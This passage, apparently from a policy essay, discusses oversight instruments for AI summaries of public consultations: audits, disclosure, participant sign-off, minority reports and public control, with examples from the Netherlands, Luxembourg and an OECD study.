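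The audit would reveal the most in this example, and the minority report partly depends on it. The vendor and the mayor's office should not choose the auditor. An ombudsman or the city's existing financial auditor could appoint one with the right to read every comment and to delay the council's vote until the city corrects the summary. A small consultation about park benches would not justify the expense of an audit, and disclosure and sign-off would probably be enough.

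### What governments have tried

Parts of these instruments are already in use, but mostly without the power to stop a process:

| Instrument | Tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Since 2022, the Dutch government's Algorithm Register has described algorithms it uses and explained how to object to decisions based on them | A duty to publish a consultation tool's objective and prompts |
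| Independent audit | Outside researchers have re-analysed Polis votes | Tests that can disqualify a tool, audits as a condition of contract renewal, and international certification |
| Sign-off | Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders voted on each statement before its release | A right for participants to correct a city's AI summary before officials receive it |
| Minority report | Researchers have tested lists of opposing AI-written statements | A dissenting report published with every AI summary |
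| Public control | Public bodies have used open-source platforms such as Polis | Publicly governed AI platforms with long-term funding |

Human checking has also worked on a small scale. DemNext describes a 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. A facilitator who has spent the day with 40 people can notice that a summary has left out an argument, but nobody has that advantage when checking a summary of 6,000 written comments.

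The Netherlands, Portugal and Spain have tried a more open way of developing tools. In February 2025, more than 90 people from government, universities, companies and civil society met in Lisbon to design three AI prototypes for public participation. The OECD reports that the governments were still testing them. Helping to design a tool gives outsiders some influence over what it does, but it doesn't let them stop a later consultation that goes wrong.

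Weinberg's plan to audit vendors before renewing their contracts would miss many consultations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examined 50 uses of AI from 22 countries, 32 of which were pilots or one-off projects. A vendor that does not expect a renewal has little reason to worry about losing it. For a one-off consultation, a city would need to test the tool before signing the contract, and could withhold part of the payment until an auditor had compared the summary with the comments.
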